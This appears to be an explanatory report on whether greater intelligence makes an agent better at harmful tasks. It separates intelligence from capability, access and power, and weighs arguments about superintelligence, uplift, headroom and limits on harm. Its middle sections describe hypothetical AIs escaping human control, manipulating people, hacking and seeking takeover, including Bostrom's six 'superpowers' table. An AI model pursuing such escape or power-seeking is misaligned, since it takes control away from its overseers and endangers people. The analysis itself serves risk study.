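# Does greater intelligence make an agent better at specific harmful tasks?

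## What do intelligence, capability, tools and power mean here?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The mathematician I. J. Good described something close to it in 1965 under the name "ultraintelligent machine", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Much of the debate since then has been about what such an agent would want and whether people could control it. People often assume without argument that it would be good at doing damage if it tried. Researchers can check this assumption one harmful task at a time. A harmful task here is a concrete activity with a checkable result that would injure people or damage property if someone did it in earnest. Researchers can compare abler people with less able ones, AI systems with human experts, and people who have an AI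 system with people who lack one. These comparisons are misleading unless researchers distinguish between intelligence, capability, access and power.

Suppose two people each have an hour to open a locked safe. One is a much better thinker, who learns faster and spots her mistakes sooner on almost any problem. In the first trial they have only their bare hands, and neither opens the safe. In the second they have identical drills, and she finishes in twenty minutes while he needs fifty. In the third only he has a drill. He again takes fifty minutes, and she fails to open the safe.

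Her intelligence was the same in all three trials, but her capability changed, because capability is what an agent can reliably do on a stated task with stated tools, information and time. "She is better at opening safes" is true in the second trial, false in the third and irrelevant in the first. The drill is a form of access, which covers the materials, accounts, permissions and physical means that an agent can use. Power is broader than any of these. It is the ability to change the world as one wishes, including through money, position, allies and equipment. If the man manages the bank that owns the safe, he can phone a colleague for the combination and open the safe without the drill, however intelligent he or she is.

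### What people mean by intelligence

Intelligence, according to Legg and Hutter (2007) in *Universal Intelligence*, measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The two computer scientists arrived at this wording after surveying dozens of earlier definitions, and it is still in use: *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, includes it. They also gave it a mathematical form. An agent, π, is a rule that turns everything the agent has seen and done so far into its next action. An environment, μ, sends back observations and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The agent's intelligence is then

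Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, the sum runs over all computable environments, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so that simple environments count for more.

In this formula, the drill is part of the environment, μ. Every agent is tested in the same environments, so comparing two agents is always like the trial in which both have identical drills. Υ is also a weighted sum, so an agent can have a higher total than another and still get less reward in a particular environment. So even under this definition, the more intelligent agent is better overall but not necessarily better at a given harmful task.

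The time allowed matters too. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 points and earns 1.0 a round from then on. The first leads by 90 points to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. They add that success in the very long run may need little intelligence, since an agent can try a vast number of possible solutions, as either person at the safe could do given a few years.

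*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes people at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". This sets a threshold relative to people, and anyone who uses it assumes we can list the domains and rank performance in each. It also answers part of this report's question by definition. If planning break-ins is a domain of interest, a superintelligence almost certainly does it better than people, because a mind that did it worse usually wouldn't count as a superintelligence. The definition leaves open whether better planning makes a break-in succeed, and whether an agent only somewhat more intelligent than people, and far from Bostrom's threshold, has any advantage at this kind of work.

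The loosest definition drops both the range of environments and the comparison with humans. It comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Müller and Cannon also quote it. An entity is intelligent roughly to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. Under this definition, a more intelligent agent that wants to do harm does more harm by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, relies on this link when he discusses the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole world into them. He writes that the AI needs only enough instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reasoning in the service of whatever goal one has, because achieving goals is what the term means. This is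 legitimate in a conceptual argument, but it provides no evidence about networks or laboratories.

People make a mistake when they infer an inner capacity from a behaviour and then use that capacity to explain the same behaviour. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, compares this to the joke in Molière about a sleeping potion that works because of its "dormitive principle". If the only sign of a burglar's intelligence is that he opened a safe, saying that he opened it because he was intelligent doesn't explain why he succeeded.

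The same definition leads to odd conclusions about people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once told an acquaintance that intelligence was the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and the acquaintance asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes the point and adds that, by that standard, the most intelligent person who ever lived was Stalin. In the online essay *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, the author imagines receiving ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. The gift would greatly increase the author's ability to achieve goals in almost any domain, but nobody would say it had made the author more intelligent.

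That essay's solution is to divide an agent's success by the resources it used. This separates the billionaire from the genius, but it is awkward for a study of harm. Money, tools, time and friends have no obvious common unit. The people at risk from an agent should also care about how much it can do in total, before dividing by resources. For example, a burglar who opens one safe with a hairpin scores well on efficiency, but a gang that uses a truckload of equipment to rob a whole street does more harm.

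A cleaner fix is to leave resources out of the definition from the start. *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's page of notes on an essay by that computer scientist, records AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. A statement signed by 52 experts, which Legg and Hutter discuss, lists what that part might contain, including reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. The useful sense of intelligence is close to both. It is the ability to learn, reason and choose effective actions across many kinds of problem, apart from the equipment and position of whoever has it. To avoid making the reasoning circular again, a researcher has to measure intelligence on one set of problems and performance on the harmful task separately. The two could then turn out to be unrelated, so finding that they go together is informative.

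### Tools and power

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, make a similar distinction. They use "intelligence" only for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, for example with the help of technology. They argue that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably and varies more between people. They infer that if machines overtook people in techne, the change would probably be drawn out, and that human organisations could keep control of AI.

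The historical half of this claim is hard to dispute. An engineer in ancient Rome presumably had much the same sort of brain as one today, but could not have built a telephone. The half about variation between people is shakier, because comparing two spreads requires a common scale. IQ is the obvious measure of intelligence, but as Legg and Hutter point out, test designers fit IQ scores to a bell curve with a fixed average, so a score gives a person's standing relative to a group, not an absolute amount of anything. We therefore can't use IQ scores to establish Jebari and Lundborg's claim, though they may well be right. A surgeon, for example, can do far more with an operating theatre than without one.

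Techne also combines two things that matter separately for harmful tasks: skill in using a tool, such as a drill, and having the tool. A chatbot can teach much of the skill in words, but it cannot provide a laboratory or a controlled material that way. We therefore split techne into capability, which we state for a given set of tools, and access, which is whether the agent has those tools.

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for dropping intelligence from the discussion and focusing on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor break the worry about superintelligence into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control.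 Those who expect superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and work on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring power.

Patel supports the first half of that picture with evidence about humans. He writes that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that make large numbers of people cooperate with someone, and that strategy games such as Go and Diplomacy give a false impression because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. Physicists do not run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. A commenter on the essay replied that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense and run as thousands of cooperating copies. That is a fair objection to reasoning from single humans, who cannot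 act in many places at once. But the commenter's scenario requires people to create such systems and give them the opportunity to act, which is a condition about access.

### From intelligence to risk in three steps

With the terms separate, the usual reasoning looks like this:

1. A more intelligent agent has more capability on many tasks.
2. Some of those tasks are harmful.
3. So more intelligence means more risk.

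To support the first step, a researcher needs agents that differ in intelligence and little else, working with the same tools, information and time. This is difficult with people, since able people tend to have better training and better-equipped employers. With AI systems, it is also unclear what "more intelligent" means. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence does not run from less to more on a single scale. Any overall score depends on how the tasks are weighted, and another weighting that is about as reasonable would give a very different result. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few humans would make, sometimes within the same area. A researcher therefore can't infer from a system's excellent IQ score how well it will do other kinds of task, or from a silly error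 that it lacks ability in general.

To keep comparisons of intelligence meaningful, Häggström suggests saying that an agent's intelligence increases when it improves along at least one dimension and gets worse along none. Under this definition, some pairs of agents can't be ranked, which seems right. A newer AI model is more intelligent than an older one only if it isn't worse along any dimension. People usually assume that newer models meet this condition, but they seldom check.

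The word "those" matters in the second step, because intelligence could help with many tasks and still not help with the harmful ones. Müller and Cannon ask why game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which already play far better than humans, pose no existential risk. One answer they consider is that the skill is too specific to carry over to other tasks. The second step therefore needs results on the harmful task itself, or on a proxy task, which is a safe task that draws on the same skills. It also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people under stated conditions, and some headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. If every competent driller already opens the safe as fast as the steel allows, greater intelligence will not make a driller faster.

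Evidence for the third step has to cover more than the agent, including who wants to do the harm, what they have access to, what has been stopping them and what defenders will do. A better plan doesn't help a group that already has a good one but lacks a crucial material, while even a mediocre plan may greatly help a group that has the material and no plan. Defenders can also use the same AI systems as attackers, and they adapt to attacks, as a bank does when it buys a thicker safe after seeing thieves drill through others.

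Ability is also separate from willingness. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon doubt this for humanlike general intelligence, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, and they would expect a superior intellect to be able to do the same. Häggström answers that an agent has to judge a proposed new goal by its present one, which is the only criterion it has until it changes its mind. On this view, a paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will judge the options by which yields more paperclips. Capability tests can't settle this dispute about what an agent will choose to do, because the tester supplies the goal. A high score shows what the agent can do on request, but it is poor evidence that the agent would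 do the same thing unasked.

The willingness to do harm often comes from someone other than the AI. Müller and Cannon reject the argument that superintelligent AI threatens human survival, but they accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people design it or use it badly. When a person uses an AI system to do harm, the person supplies the intention and usually the materials, and the AI serves as a tool. An AI acting alone is the agent, so it has to find its own tools.

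When an AI acts alone, the relevant comparison is with human experts on the whole task. When a person uses an AI, the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do with the AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers measure uplift in controlled trials. A system could beat most experts on a written test and yet add little for a novice who already has a search engine but has no laboratory. It could also fail at the whole task on its own and still greatly help someone who was stuck on one step.

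Narayanan and Kapoor think the first comparison is with the wrong opponent. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using it, so they think AI should be compared with humans who have the same AI. This is the realistic case for defenders. The argument is weaker where the human has nothing to add, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it.

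## Why would greater intelligence help an agent do harm, and why might it not?

People argued about how dangerous a superior mind would be long before anyone could test an AI system on a harmful task. Those who saw a danger pointed mainly to games such as chess and to the power humans have over other animals. Sceptics point to human history and to the many clever people who have very little power.

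### Humans and chimpanzees

What happens to the world's chimpanzees now depends largely on humans, who did not get into that position by being stronger. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes how some people reason from this fact to a warning about AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, and chimpanzees do not decide what happens to humans.
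2. The main reason is that humans are more intelligent.
3. An agent that exceeded humans by a similar margin would gain a similar advantage over them.

Bostrom makes the same argument with gorillas.

Few people dispute that humans have more power than other species, although Carlsmith notes that their control has limits; cities still have rats, for example. It is harder to show that a further gain in intelligence would bring a similar gain in power, because most earlier gains did not. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that elephants do not rule gnats. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised the same problem. Brains grew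 far more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, but the earlier growth produced nothing like human power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a person as a person compares to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant and a mouse.

One answer is that extra intelligence does little for an animal below a certain threshold, above which a species can build up a culture and live off the results. Magnus Vinding's *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* quotes this idea from a discussion between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor. It would explain why chimpanzees never ruled mice. But if humans owe their position to a culture that took a certain level of intelligence to start, then falling below that level is a severe handicap, while being far above it isn't necessarily a great advantage.

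Members of the reading group disagreed about the capabilities of early humans, who had modern brains and few possessions. One thought that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to us. Another replied that Stone Age people had already spread all over the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. The first answered that they had done it with clothes, fire and stone tools.

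Carlsmith calls the species argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". His main reservation is that chimpanzees didn't deliberately steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI systems and what they let those systems do. He still thinks caution is right, partly because human brains are nowhere near any hard limit. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip can run at about two billion cycles a second, some ten million times faster. But a cycle is much less than a thought, so the ratio doesn't measure how much better a machine could think.

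The comparison with chimpanzees is also a poor guide to particular tasks, such as breaking into a computer network. Chimpanzees cannot do this at all, but people can and AI systems can to some extent, so the question is how much better one competent agent is than another.

### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom is more specific about tasks, listing six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The table gives the use of each, following *Superintelligence 8*, and the last column adds the access an AI would need to benefit from it.

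| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving itself | Computing power and data |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Information about opponents, and a position from which to act |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, influencing what people do | People who will listen |
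| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Some connection to the target |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Laboratories, materials and time for experiments |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover | Permission to trade, or someone to trade in its name |

Bostrom says an AI has one of these superpowers only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A system that hacks better than any living person would not qualify if the world's security teams, working together with their own software, could still keep it out. The list therefore suits the question of world takeover, but a system far below this threshold could still empty bank accounts or shut down a hospital.

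To get from the list to a takeover, one has to assume that ability in one area can produce ability in others (for example, that an AI with strong research skills could give itself social skills), that the AI can get what is in the last column, and that the rest of the world doesn't adapt in time. The reading group debated adaptation by imagining an AI that was superb at trading shares but could do nothing else. One participant feared that it would collect trillions of dollars, which its owners could turn into other kinds of power. Another thought that the world would first close the stock markets and make people sign for their shares in person. That response is plausible when everyone can see the AI's success, but less plausible for hacking, because people may not notice a break-in and so can't react to it.

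### The chess argument

People often doubt that a superintelligence would be dangerous when nobody can tell them exactly how it would do harm. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggests a reply, which is that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. He can't predict either player's moves, because he can only guess at the best move in each position, and his guess would be the same whoever was playing. He can still predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city can predict that they will get there without knowing any of the turns.

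Making such a prediction requires knowing what the agent wants, that it plans well enough to get it, and that it understands the setting. For example, a brilliant driver who doesn't know the city may reach the airport too late for a flight.

Chess players can put numbers on this. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

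where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, starts from a personal rating of about 1,100. The chance of beating a master rated 2,200 comes out at about 1 in 500, and the chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, rated 2,853, at about 1 in 24,000. The formula is crude for gaps this large, and titotal suspects that the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk.

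Many less intelligent agents working together may not make up for the difference either. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* offers to bet the author's life savings that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, would beat all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day. Nobody has run that match, but few chess players would bet on the grandmasters.

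However, a reader of *Belief in Intelligence* observed that we expect Kasparov to win because he has a record of beating ordinary masters. Nobody infers his strength from his general intelligence. Whether an AI system has a comparable record at a harmful task is in dispute. The chess argument is a good reply to the claim that an AI can't do harm because nobody can describe how it would, but it gives no reason to believe that the AI is good at the task.

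Chess is also unusually fair and orderly. Both players start with the same pieces and see the whole board, and chance plays no part. A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* objects that people act in the real world under great uncertainty, where an intelligence advantage matters only on average over a very long time. Someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would still struggle to give a better forecast of the weather a year from now. How much this uncertainty helps defenders depends on how often an attacker can try. A criminal who probes thousands of networks makes enough attempts to benefit from an advantage that appears only on average, but one who relies on a single plot may not.

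### Culture and cooperation

Grace thinks that people who use the species argument have misread human history. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks brought to him from across the oceans. Most of what Bob has came from the intelligence of everyone who lived between Alice and him, who shared and saved their discoveries. Bob also lives among people who cooperate on an enormous scale, helped by banks and instant messaging. Without these advantages, Grace thinks human-level intelligence gets you "nearly nothing". Carlsmith similarly concedes that a single human without education or equipment would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

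Grace argues that it is a mistake to expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to achieve what whole societies achieve. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann, whose intelligence was legendary, worked on it. Grace finds it plausible that the project would have needed twice as much labour without a few individuals, though her most likely candidates did more managing than science. She writes that anyone who expects a better weapon from an entity slightly smarter than one person is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

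Grace answers much of this argument herself. An AI can read a great deal of what culture has recorded, and she guesses that AI systems will be better than people at using that knowledge and at coordinating with each other. Developers can also run many copies of a system. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could form groups and use technology as people do, without the limits that human members place on a company. At some point, the AI systems would themselves make up the society in Grace's comparison. She accepts this, and thinks that AI systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could.

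In a footnote, she makes an exception for problems on which a crowd does no better than its best member. If the hardest mathematical problem that anyone can solve is at level 9, humanity as a whole can't solve one at level 10, and the first AI that can has overtaken everyone combined. Spotting a software flaw that every expert has missed may be such a problem, but building an atomic bomb is not, because most of the work consists of a great many ordinary tasks.

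Reading has limits as well. People learn by copying habits and living among others, and a factory embodies knowledge that its owner may never have seen written down. Society also gives people jobs and legal rights and listens to them, and it may not do the same for an AI. If an AI's wages go to its owner, the AI doesn't get richer by working.

This argument is stronger against world takeover than against smaller harms. An attacker can do harm without outdoing civilization, because the shared stock that makes Bob comfortable also includes explosives, industrial chemicals and computer networks. Bob could use these to do far more damage than Alice, even with only average intelligence. Attackers also don't always need society to grant them access. In a network break-in, for example, they use their own skill to get into accounts.

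### What intelligence buys among people

Grace finds little evidence that intelligent people are conspicuously powerful, though we would expect them to be if intelligence were an overwhelming advantage. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are a little more intelligent than the public, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". She also notes that many of the people whose cognitive skills bring them great success are writers, actors and comedians, who use those skills to impress people. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, less often become extremely rich and famous.

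Patel, who traces power to authority and trust, suggests that scientific intelligence may be even less correlated with extreme power than height is. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that powerful people hire physicists. Both can be right, because intelligence may be very useful even when most of the benefit goes to whoever employs it, as happened with Trevithick and his steam engine. This matters for harm because an AI system is hired intelligence that costs much less than a team of scientists and is available to people no scientist would work for.

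Evidence about income and office is only indirect evidence about harmful tasks. Many clever people don't want money or power, and a mathematician who turns down a job at a bank earns less by choice.

Patel also thinks that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. Patel thinks this is because smarter societies cooperate and save more. Critics dispute the national IQ data, and prosperity may raise test scores through schooling and nutrition. If Patel is right, though, the main concern is large numbers of AI systems working together. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

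Defenders of the species argument reply to all evidence about people that humans are too alike for it to matter. The gap between a dull person and a genius might be tiny compared with the gap between a genius and a superintelligence. Grace doubts that the human range is so small. In chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best players from the worst. For the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random, she relies on guesses from an online forum, which run from 400 to 2,800 points. The human range could therefore be five times as wide as that gap or narrower than it, so this comparison doesn't settle much. The history of computer chess is better evidence. By her account, programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and world champion level in 1997, so they took about four decades to cross the human range.

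That shows how wide the range is, but not how far performance can go beyond it. The chess program Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3,549, nearly 700 points above Carlsen's. Other tasks may have much less room for improvement beyond the range, as Grace also points out.

### Tools, and people who have them

Vinding objects to separating intelligence from tools. He is responding to a conversation that began with the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. He replies that a clever head on a body without limbs could not escape from a lion and could only think of the tools it wished it had. Humans had hands with fine motor control, vocal cords, an upright walk and a brain that can acquire culture. He regards the brain as a collection of tools too, so it is "tools all the way down". He accepts that IQ differences have consequences, but he compares a single measure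 of intelligence to a country's GDP, which is informative but depends on countless things, and nobody fears an explosion when GDP reaches a certain level.

Vinding also doubts that the abilities of a great mathematician are the ones that win power. Von Neumann reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the enemy tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Vinding doesn't think someone whose brain was optimized for taking over the world would say this.

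The other side in that conversation held that tools amplify differences in intelligence, because a cleverer agent gets more out of a good tool and a more technologically advanced world gives it more to work with. Vinding answers that everyone else in such a world is more capable too, that the AI has more technology to master, and that people may understand the risks better. There is probably no general answer, because tools differ. A calculator narrows the gap between people who are good and bad at arithmetic, while a programming language may widen the gap between clear and muddled thinkers.

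In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have the same AI. The comparison relies partly on their view that human slowness, though an important limitation, is irrelevant to most tasks. Where a job such as controlling a nuclear reactor needs superhuman speed, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part, and people keep control of the whole.

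In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes beating the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. A month later they played again, each with a computer to consult, and drew 3–3. The computers had cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics. But according to oliviahelens, the human half of human–computer chess teams had become useless by about 2013.

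The same blogger objects that Narayanan and Kapoor guarantee their conclusion by crediting every improvement in AI to the people who use it. The objection is partly fair, but researchers can still learn something from the comparison by measuring whether the person adds anything to what the AI does alone. A reader of Grace's essay reasoned that if an AI is better than a human, two AIs should be better than a human with an AI.

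Protein structure prediction is oliviahelens's example of a task where speed was not the obstacle. The program AlphaFold raised accuracy on this task from about 40% to about 90%. This is evidence against the claim about speed, but weaker evidence against the claim about tools, because researchers were already using software to get the earlier results, and biologists now use AlphaFold as another tool.

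The blogger Scott Alexander argued that evolution on the African savanna had no reason to perfect human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their case had never rested on biology. In their view, people owe their abilities to their mastery of tools, including AI, so an advance in AI will often improve human abilities too. How reassuring this is depends on who is under attack. A large bank can run the same AI as the criminals who are after its money, but a small hospital may have nothing comparable.

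### Different predictions for different tasks

Everyone in this dispute agrees that intelligence is of some use, but they disagree about how much it adds when agents have the same tools, information and time. Researchers can test this on a particular task.

If the chess argument is right, more capable AI models should do better at a harmful task than weaker ones, and keep improving after they pass the best human experts. On Grace's view, this should happen mainly where the work consists of thinking and the relevant knowledge is written down. Breaking into networks fits that description fairly well, so on both views we might expect a large advantage there. The two views differ more on dangerous biological work. If intelligence matters most, a novice with a very capable AI adviser should get much further in a laboratory than a novice with a search engine. If Grace is right about habits and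 tacit knowledge, the AI adviser should give the novice a better plan on paper, but the novice should have much the same trouble at the bench. On a weapons project, she would expect a superb designer to save some labour but still need most of the workforce.

To test Narayanan and Kapoor's view, researchers would have to compare an AI working alone with trained people who have the same AI. If their view is right, the people should do at least as well as the AI alone on most tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Patel's argument implies that an AI will gain least from greater intelligence where it needs many people to accept its authority.

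Such tests cannot settle part of the dispute, because no existing agent exceeds people in intelligence by as much as people exceed chimpanzees. A small advantage today does not rule out a large one later. The chess programs of the 1950s played like amateurs, and nobody could have predicted from their games when a program would beat the world champion, or whether one ever would.

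## What limits how far a better mind can improve a harmful task?

How much a better mind can improve a harmful task depends partly on headroom, which is how far performance can rise above the best human level. No program can beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, because a careful person never loses. Chess programs, however, kept improving for decades after they overtook the world champion, because even champions play far from perfectly. On a harmful task with little headroom, a superintelligence could do hardly better than a competent criminal. Even with plenty of headroom, it could fail at a step that thinking doesn't help with, or lose to an opponent with far more resources.

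### Headroom

Grace gives several reasons why a task might have little or a lot of headroom. The table lists them with her examples and adds a harmful task that seems to fit each.

| Headroom | Reason | Grace's example | A harmful task that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | People already come close to the known best | Solving a Rubik's cube | Getting more energy out of a given explosive |
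| Little | People already get most of the value | Designing a fork | Designing a knife |
| Little | Doing better soon becomes intractable | Forecasting the weather much further ahead | Guessing a well-made encryption key |
| Much | Rivals compete, so it keeps paying to be better than the other side | Prosecutors and defence lawyers | Getting past a network's defenders |
| Much | Thinking time sets the pace, and twice as fast is twice as good | Some science, but not medicine | Searching software for flaws |
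| Much | The best possible may be far beyond anything so far | Chess, perhaps | Designing new molecules, including toxic ones |
| Much | People use poor methods | Mental arithmetic | Running thousands of frauds at once |

She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but she considers it an open question.

Real tasks seldom fit in a single row. Someone breaking into a network may search its software for flaws, which a faster thinker finds sooner, but then run into encryption that nobody can break by trying keys. A break-in is also a contest, where headroom only means that one side can get ahead of the other. If prosecutors and defence lawyers both get superb AI help, Grace expects trial outcomes to stay much the same.

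Something similar has happened in chess. The best engines would easily beat any grandmaster in an even game. But when they play each other, or when correspondence players consult them, the great majority of games are draws, according to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026). A top engine therefore has very little advantage over another top engine.

Intractable problems are less of an obstacle than they sound, because an approximate answer is often good enough. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal, but to store an exact solution for 30 electrons on a grid of only ten points in each direction, a computer would need 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists get useful results from approximations instead. But approximations have errors, and the usual way to find them is to make the thing and test it. Testing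 takes materials and time, so even an agent that is brilliant at design would usually have to do some physical work.

### Chains of steps

A harmful task may involve many kinds of work, and intelligence helps more with some than with others. Suppose a group wants to make and use a weapon. It has a 0.5 chance of planning the project well, a 0.4 chance of arriving at a workable design, a 0.1 chance of getting the materials, a 0.3 chance of producing the weapon and a 0.5 chance of delivering it. Each figure is the chance of completing that step once the group has completed the earlier ones. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any chain. The group succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is

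0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.003

or 3 in 1,000. Now give the group an adviser so intelligent that planning and design never fail. Those two figures become 1, and the chance of success rises to 0.015. That is five times higher, and no adviser who helps only with planning and design could raise it further. In general, perfecting some of the steps multiplies the chance of success by at most 1 divided by the product of their probabilities, which here is 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5.

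The most an adviser can improve a group's chances depends heavily on how skilled the group already is. If novices have a 0.05 chance of planning well and a 0.02 chance of finding a workable design, the same adviser makes them 1,000 times more likely to succeed. Their chance of success is still only 0.015, because materials, production and delivery limit them as much as anyone else. Such an adviser closes the gap between novices and experts without making the experts very dangerous. That may still be bad, since there are far more novices than experts.

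One weakness of this model is that it treats the steps as separate. A clever adviser might persuade a supplier to sell, or redesign the weapon around something easier to get. If this doubles the chance of getting the materials, from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall chance rises to 0.03, ten times its original value. A cleverer agent may also switch to a plan with fewer difficult steps, which the model does not cover unless somebody works out the chain for that plan too. The fivefold ceiling therefore applies to one fixed plan and is a poor guide to what an agent could do if free to choose among plans.

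Repeated attempts make a small chance matter more. If a single attempt succeeds with probability P, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − P)^n

Over 20 attempts, a 0.003 chance of success per attempt becomes about a 6% chance of at least one success, and a 0.015 chance becomes about 26%. A better adviser can therefore turn a threat that will probably never materialise into one with a fair chance of doing so.

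Those percentages assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. This is rarely quite true, since a group that fails may learn from its mistake, or the police may arrest its members. The attempts may also share a cause of failure. Suppose that one group in ten has a supplier and the other nine will never find one. A group with a supplier has a 3% chance on each attempt and a 46% chance over 20 attempts, so the average over all groups is 4.6%. With perfect planning and design, those chances rise to 15% and 96%, and the average rises to 9.6%. The adviser now only about doubles the risk, whereas it more than quadrupled the risk when the attempts were independent. More attempts could never take the average above 10%, because nine groups in ten have no supplier.

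### Waiting

Thinking faster runs into a similar limit. In the 1960s the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a part takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Take a ten-month project that consists of six months of thinking and four months of waiting for deliveries, experiments and construction. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes less than two days, but the waiting still takes four months. The project is about 2.5 times faster, and even instant thought would hardly improve on that.

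If thinking took 95% of the time, the same improvement would make the project about 17 times faster. Searching for flaws in software is probably near that end of the range, because a computer can run most of the tests itself. Growing something in a laboratory is further from it, because better thinking doesn't make cells divide faster.

A better thinker may shorten the waiting too, by choosing more informative experiments and needing fewer of them. If the project above also needed only half as much waiting, it would be nearly five times faster. Careful thought can replace experiments much more in some fields than in others, and people who disagree about how fast a superintelligence could act often disagree about how many experiments it could skip.

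### Things nobody can predict

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that in some areas a superintelligence could not come close to predicting the future that well, however much computing power it had.

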